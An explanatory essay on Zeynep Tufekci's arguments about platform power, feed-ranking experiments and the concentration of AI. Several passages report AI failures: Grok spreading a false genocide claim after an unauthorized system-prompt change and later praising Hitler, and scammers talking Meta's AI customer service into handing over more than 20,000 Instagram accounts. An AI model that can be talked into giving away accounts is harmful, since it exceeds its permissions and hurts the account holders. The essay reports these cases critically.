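For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behavior, and for ten days the extension moved these posts down for some users and up for others. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes.

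One likely reason this experiment had an effect when the 2020 experiments didn't is that a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts but added political and untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of content, which they had good reason to think mattered. Their result is therefore better evidence of what a platform could do on purpose than of what ordinary ranking does.

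Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested how X's ordinary ranking of posts affects users' political views. In 2023, they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Their party allegiance and their dislike of the other party didn't change significantly.

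Users who moved off the algorithmic feed showed no comparable effect. The researchers trace this to the accounts people follow. The feed had introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed those activists and kept seeing their posts after leaving the algorithmic feed.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on the 2020 results, because Guess and colleagues only took people off algorithmic feeds, which most of them had been using for years. If Facebook's ranking had already shaped their views and the accounts they followed, switching it off for three months might well have had no measurable effect. This doesn't show that Facebook's ranking did shape them, since X in 2023 was a different platform with a different owner. A similar experiment on Facebook would need people who had never used its ranked feed, and they are hard to find.

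### Has anyone used this power, and could outsiders tell?

A rightward tilt on X doesn't show that anyone at X intended it. Software that ranks posts by predicted engagement could produce that tilt if conservative activists wrote the posts that got the most replies. Tufekci makes the same point about Ferguson in her book, where she says that there was no plot and that it didn't matter whether Facebook's staff sympathized with the protesters.

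However, platforms have sometimes used this power deliberately. Meta's emergency changes in 2020 altered what much of the country saw during a presidential election, because the company thought this would reduce harm. Twitter acted out of greater self-interest. Schiffer and Newton (2023) reported in *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system for showing you all his tweets first* that Twitter's engineers multiplied the ranking score of Musk's posts by a thousand after one of his Super Bowl tweets got fewer views than President Biden's. Both cases involve power over attention, but there is no good evidence that a platform has secretly set out to swing an election, let alone that one has succeeded.

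Tufekci adds that if a platform had influenced an election, outsiders might not know. Everyone sees the same television news, so when Turkish channels ignored the Gezi Park protests in 2013, people marched to their doors and demanded coverage. On Facebook, nobody can see anyone else's feed. Many users didn't even know that software ordered their posts. When Tufekci asked a class of twenty students how Facebook did it, only two knew. Caplan and boyd (2016), in *Who Controls the Public Sphere in an Era of Algorithms?*, likewise thought that Facebook could play a larger part in the 2016 election than people "would ever know".

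The experiments on X show that she was partly wrong about this. Outsiders can now measure how a feed affects people without the platform's permission, if they can recruit enough volunteers and have another feed to compare it with. Such experiments could reveal a steady bias affecting everyone. They would probably miss a message that a platform showed for one day to selected voters in one state, because researchers would need the right people in their sample and would have to know in advance what to look for. Millions of Americans saw Facebook's "I Voted" button in 2010, but they could not have known that it was raising turnout until Facebook's researchers and their academic colleagues published the result almost two years later.

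## Does the essay anticipate her later views on AI?

The essay partly anticipates Tufekci's later views on AI, which share three of its concerns: private companies control infrastructure that everyone depends on, they can adjust what people see without telling them, and data about people gives power over them. But she has also come to argue that companies don't fully control their own AI systems, and that neither a few companies nor one country can keep the technology to themselves. The essay's abstract contains neither claim and seems to conflict with the second.

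### The TED talks

Tufekci turned to machine learning within months of the essay. *The deciders* (2016), a blog report, places her first talk on the subject at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016. In that talk, *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important*, she retold the Ferguson story. The essay's abstract holds the platforms' owners responsible for what users see, but in the talk she said of Facebook's feed that "the machine made this decision for us". She explained that a programmer used to give a computer exact instructions, but a machine-learning system finds patterns in large amounts of data, and nobody really understands what it has learned.

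Tufekci's main example was hiring software that learns from a company's best current employees and looks for more people like them. At a conference, she asked a senior manager how the manager would know if her system was rejecting people likely to become depressed, or women likely to become pregnant. The software would have no variable labeled for either, and the company could still be hiring equal numbers of men and women. The manager said she didn't want to hear another word about it. Facebook "likes" make the same kind of inference possible, but a company using hiring software may not know what is being inferred.

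Her 2017 talk, *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, is closer to the essay. She said the main danger was "how the people in power will use artificial intelligence to control us", and named Facebook, Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies developing the technology. She described their services as "persuasion architectures". A supermarket uses a simple one when it puts candy by the checkout at children's eye level, but every customer sees the same candy. A platform can look for each person's weakness and exploit it on a private screen. For instance, software that sells trips to Las Vegas might learn, without its owners' knowledge, to target people with bipolar disorder who are about to become manic, because they tend to overspend.

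She then told her audience that either Facebook's ads don't work and its market value of nearly half a trillion dollars is a con, or its power to influence people is a serious worry. But a company can get very rich from ads without being able to steer most people. If an ad costs one cent to show and a sale earns $100, the ad pays for itself when it produces one extra sale for every 10,000 people who see it. That is an effect of 0.01 percentage points, far smaller than the one in Facebook's voting experiment.

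### Toronto's data

In May 2019, Tufekci (2019) wrote an expert opinion for a Toronto law firm on a neighborhood that Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, wanted to build on the city's waterfront. The plans called for sensors almost everywhere, including in homes, traffic lights and garbage cans. In the opinion, she directly linked the platforms' control of data to who would lead in AI.

Sidewalk Labs proposed to strip names from much of the data and share it with other organizations, so that Google wouldn't have it all to itself. Tufekci objected that removing names doesn't make people anonymous. She cited MIT researchers who compared two sets of nameless records from Singapore, one from a mobile operator and one from a transport network. They could match about 17 percent of individuals with a week of data and more than 55 percent with a month. Removing more detail would leave the data of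 little use to Google's competitors. If Sidewalk Labs shared nothing, only Google could train AI on the records of a whole city, which would be "a significant competitive advantage to an already giant and dominant corporation".

Openness, which in the essay protects people from a platform's owner, would have exposed people in Toronto to everybody else. The only solution Tufekci saw was to collect much less data, but the whole Toronto project depended on collecting it.

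She also thought that a company could keep its promises about data and still profit from it. A London hospital trust had given DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury, and the British regulator found that the trust had broken data protection law. Tufekci argued that the rest of Google could use what DeepMind learned from those records without ever seeing them. Similarly, a company might discover in Toronto which walking patterns predict depression, delete the Toronto data, and apply the discovery to people in other cities who were never asked for consent. Sidewalk Labs dropped the Toronto project in May 2020, so her concern about it was never tested.

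### Can anyone contain AI?

By February 2025, Tufekci was arguing that AI would spread no matter what the leading companies did. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that she said performed on par with America's best and might have cost a fraction as much to develop. In her *New York Times* column *The dangerous A.I. nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*, she concluded that "it was never going to be possible to contain" the technology, least of all by restricting chip exports.

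She compared AI with nuclear weapons. Each bomb takes steel and fissile material to build. A new AI model is very expensive to develop, but its weights are numbers that anyone who has them can copy, and some models fit on a USB stick. DeepSeek's model was open-weight, so other people could download and run it themselves, and many companies were already building on it. Tufekci called containment a "self-serving fiction" spread by an industry that wanted the government to "kneecap its competitors". She wrote that America could not regain its dominance because "the technology, the data and the expertise that created it are already distributed" around the world.

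This is hard to reconcile with her view that exclusive data from Toronto would entrench Google. Both views can be right if they concern different data. Language models learn largely from text that any company can gather from the web, but only the owner of a city's sensors has their records, and only Facebook has its users' private messages. Her 2019 argument therefore applies better to predicting people's health or purchases than to building a chatbot.

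The conflict with the essay is smaller than it looks. The internet's protocols stayed open too, and Hani could still publish, but his readers were on Facebook. Similarly, anyone might be able to obtain a good AI model while most people use one through a large company's service. In the same column, Tufekci asks how corporations and governments could use existing AI "to entrench their dominance". The essay's abstract explains why people gathered on a few platforms, but the column doesn't explain how companies would stay dominant with a technology that is so easy to copy.

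She may also underrate the importance of chips. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but running a large model for millions of people takes a lot of hardware. She concedes that DeepSeek may have had a stash of forbidden Nvidia chips. If so, some chips got past the export controls, but they were valuable enough to justify the effort of evading those controls.

### Grok's instructions

Three months later, an incident with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok could have served as an example in the essay. Grok answers questions on X, and in May 2025 it started ranting about a nonexistent genocide of white people in South Africa, regardless of what users had asked. The cause was a change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, which users don't normally see. Musk's company xAI said nobody had authorized the change.

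Tufekci wrote about this in *For One Hilarious, Terrifying Day, Elon Musk's Chatbot Lost Its Mind*, published on May 17. Conspiracy Watch summarizes her point as the "dangers of concentrated power," because one engineer could affect what millions of people believe. This resembles Facebook's hidden adjustment of what people see, but it goes further, because a chatbot composes the answer rather than only promoting or burying what people have posted. People noticed this change because it was so crude. A prompt that made Grok slightly less favorable to one candidate would have been much harder to notice.

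In July, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Grok soon praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. In her second column, which the Everett *Herald* reprinted as *'Garbage in, garbage out' behind AI's Nazi meltdown*, Tufekci called language models "plausibility engines", which produce whatever seems most plausible given the data they learned from, and concluded that they "can only be nudged, not controlled or directed". A year earlier, Google had instructed its Gemini model not to make its pictures of people too white and male, and the model produced images of Black Nazis and female popes.

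The owner of a chatbot can therefore change what millions of people read without knowing exactly what they will read. But "not controlled" is too strong a description of her own examples. Grok and Gemini both moved in roughly the direction of their new instructions and then went much too far, and Grok stopped talking about South Africa once xAI fixed the prompt. An owner who wanted only a modest political tilt and tested patiently for it might well get one.

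### The wrong nightmares

On December 2, 2025, Tufekci gave a keynote at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to a crowd of nearly 10,000, according to Princeton University's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025). According to Yin's notes on the talk in *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she said that people regularly misjudge new technologies by assuming that whoever holds power now will control them. The Catholic Church expected the printing press to produce more Bibles and indulgences, but the Reformation followed. In 2012, people assumed that Democrats would always be better at using social media. Reading the 2016 essay as a prediction that Facebook and Google would own AI would repeat this mistake.

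Most of the talk was about harm that AI can do without a powerful owner. Many institutions rely on certain things being difficult. Princeton University's *Are we having the wrong AI nightmares?*, a statement of her research group's approach, gives two examples: a well-tailored cover letter, which used to show that an applicant really wanted the job, and video evidence that supports an alibi. AI makes both easy to produce. It can do this damage if it is cheap and good enough, even if it isn't better than people at anything.

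Tufekci's argument at NeurIPS almost reverses the essay's. Easy publishing on the open internet let people like Hani get around the gatekeepers, but she expected easy AI writing to bring gatekeepers back, because employers who can't trust cover letters will hire through their own networks or from elite universities. Ingram's *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?* relays *The Atlantic*'s report of an exchange at the session. A man in the audience said that he and others in the field already knew about these problems, and Tufekci replied that she mostly heard them discussing mass unemployment and human extinction.

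The talk did return to the power of companies. According to Yin's notes, Tufekci predicted that coding tools alone wouldn't earn enough to justify AI companies' valuations, so the companies would turn to advertising and product placement. They would then have a reason to build chatbots that people trust and keep talking to, including about news and immigration. The experiment on Facebook ads gives her prediction some support, since it suggests most people would rather see ads than pay. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, though it said they would not influence the answers. But businesses pay for AI in a way they never paid for Facebook, so the industry depends less on ads than the platforms did.

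She also feared that people who can no longer tell what is real will ask for surveillance. Fulbright UK's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 lecture in which she warned that using iris scans to prove who is human could leave a few technology companies holding billions of biometric records. That would be a control point in Benkler's sense, created by insecurity. At NeurIPS she had suggested cryptography instead. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, people can prove that they are adults without revealing anything else about themselves. This is close in spirit to the open internet, which also let strangers deal with each other through shared rules, without one company in the middle.

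Later that month, she described in a *New York Times* essay how scammers had talked Meta's AI customer service into handing over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts (quoted at length in *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I*, Simanaitis, 2026). She argued that the technology was working as designed, because language models produce probable answers and don't reason or determine what is true. She made an exception for coding and other work that a computer can check. That exception covers the long-open mathematical problems that AI systems solved later in 2026, but those proofs are hard to explain without some form of reasoning. Her worries about power don't depend on whether language models can reason. If chatbots reason well, people will have more cause to trust them, which will give the chatbots' owners more influence.

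### Do the causes of concentration carry over?

The essay explains the closing of the open internet mainly by network effects, which are much weaker for AI. People who leave Facebook lose touch with the friends who stay, which doesn't happen when they switch chatbots. Replacing a chatbot that remembers years of conversations may be annoying, but users can do it without waiting for anyone else to switch.

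The cost of training AI models, however, favors large companies. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $50 a year. A company with 100 million users would need $60 from each to cover its first-year costs, while a rival with one million users would need $1,050 from each. Starting a blog never required such a large upfront investment. This expense can limit a market to very few companies even when users are free to leave.

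Open-weight models change this calculation because the small rival can download one and pay nothing for training. Even if serving each user costs it $70, it can nearly match the large company. After DeepSeek's release, Bhide (2025) similarly argued that cheaper models would free developers from large operators that subsidize them to lock them in.

People were using this alternative within weeks of DeepSeek's release. Tufekci wrote that companies were building on the model and individuals were downloading it, or querying it for a tiny fraction of what OpenAI charged. A large company that wants to charge much more has to offer something clearly better.

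The companies at the top have changed as well. When the essay appeared, OpenAI was a few weeks old and Anthropic didn't exist. Both now compete with Google to build the strongest model, so owning a platform in 2016 did not guarantee the lead in AI.

The case for concentration depends less on the models than on the resources around them. PYMNTS summarizes an argument by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, that AI is consolidating around companies that already control data, computing power and digital distribution. Distribution is probably the most important for the essay's argument. In a March 2025 lecture at MIT, reported in The Tech's *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* (2025), Tufekci said that cars beat horses because they were easier to get, not because they were faster. If AI spreads the same way, a company that can put an adequate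 assistant on everyone's phone has an advantage over one with a slightly better model. Google and Apple own the phone operating systems, and Meta and X can put a chatbot next to their feeds.

Some of the people who gain from the concentration of power also worry about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is deeply uneasy about how quickly and accidentally it has happened (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also fit the essay's image of pirates becoming CEOs better than Facebook and Google did. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall that the founders of both labs feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI and presented their labs as trustworthy alternatives. They argue that the same market incentives then co-opted the founders.

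Open-weight models are a weaker check on this kind of power than on prices. They depend on somebody continuing to pay for training and give away the result, and a company that publishes one model can keep the next to itself. Most people will also never download one and will use whatever assistant comes with an app, where the app's owner writes the system prompt whether the model is open or closed. A business that dislikes its AI supplier's terms can switch, but an X user who asks Grok about South Africa will have reason to try another chatbot only if something in the answer makes them suspicious.
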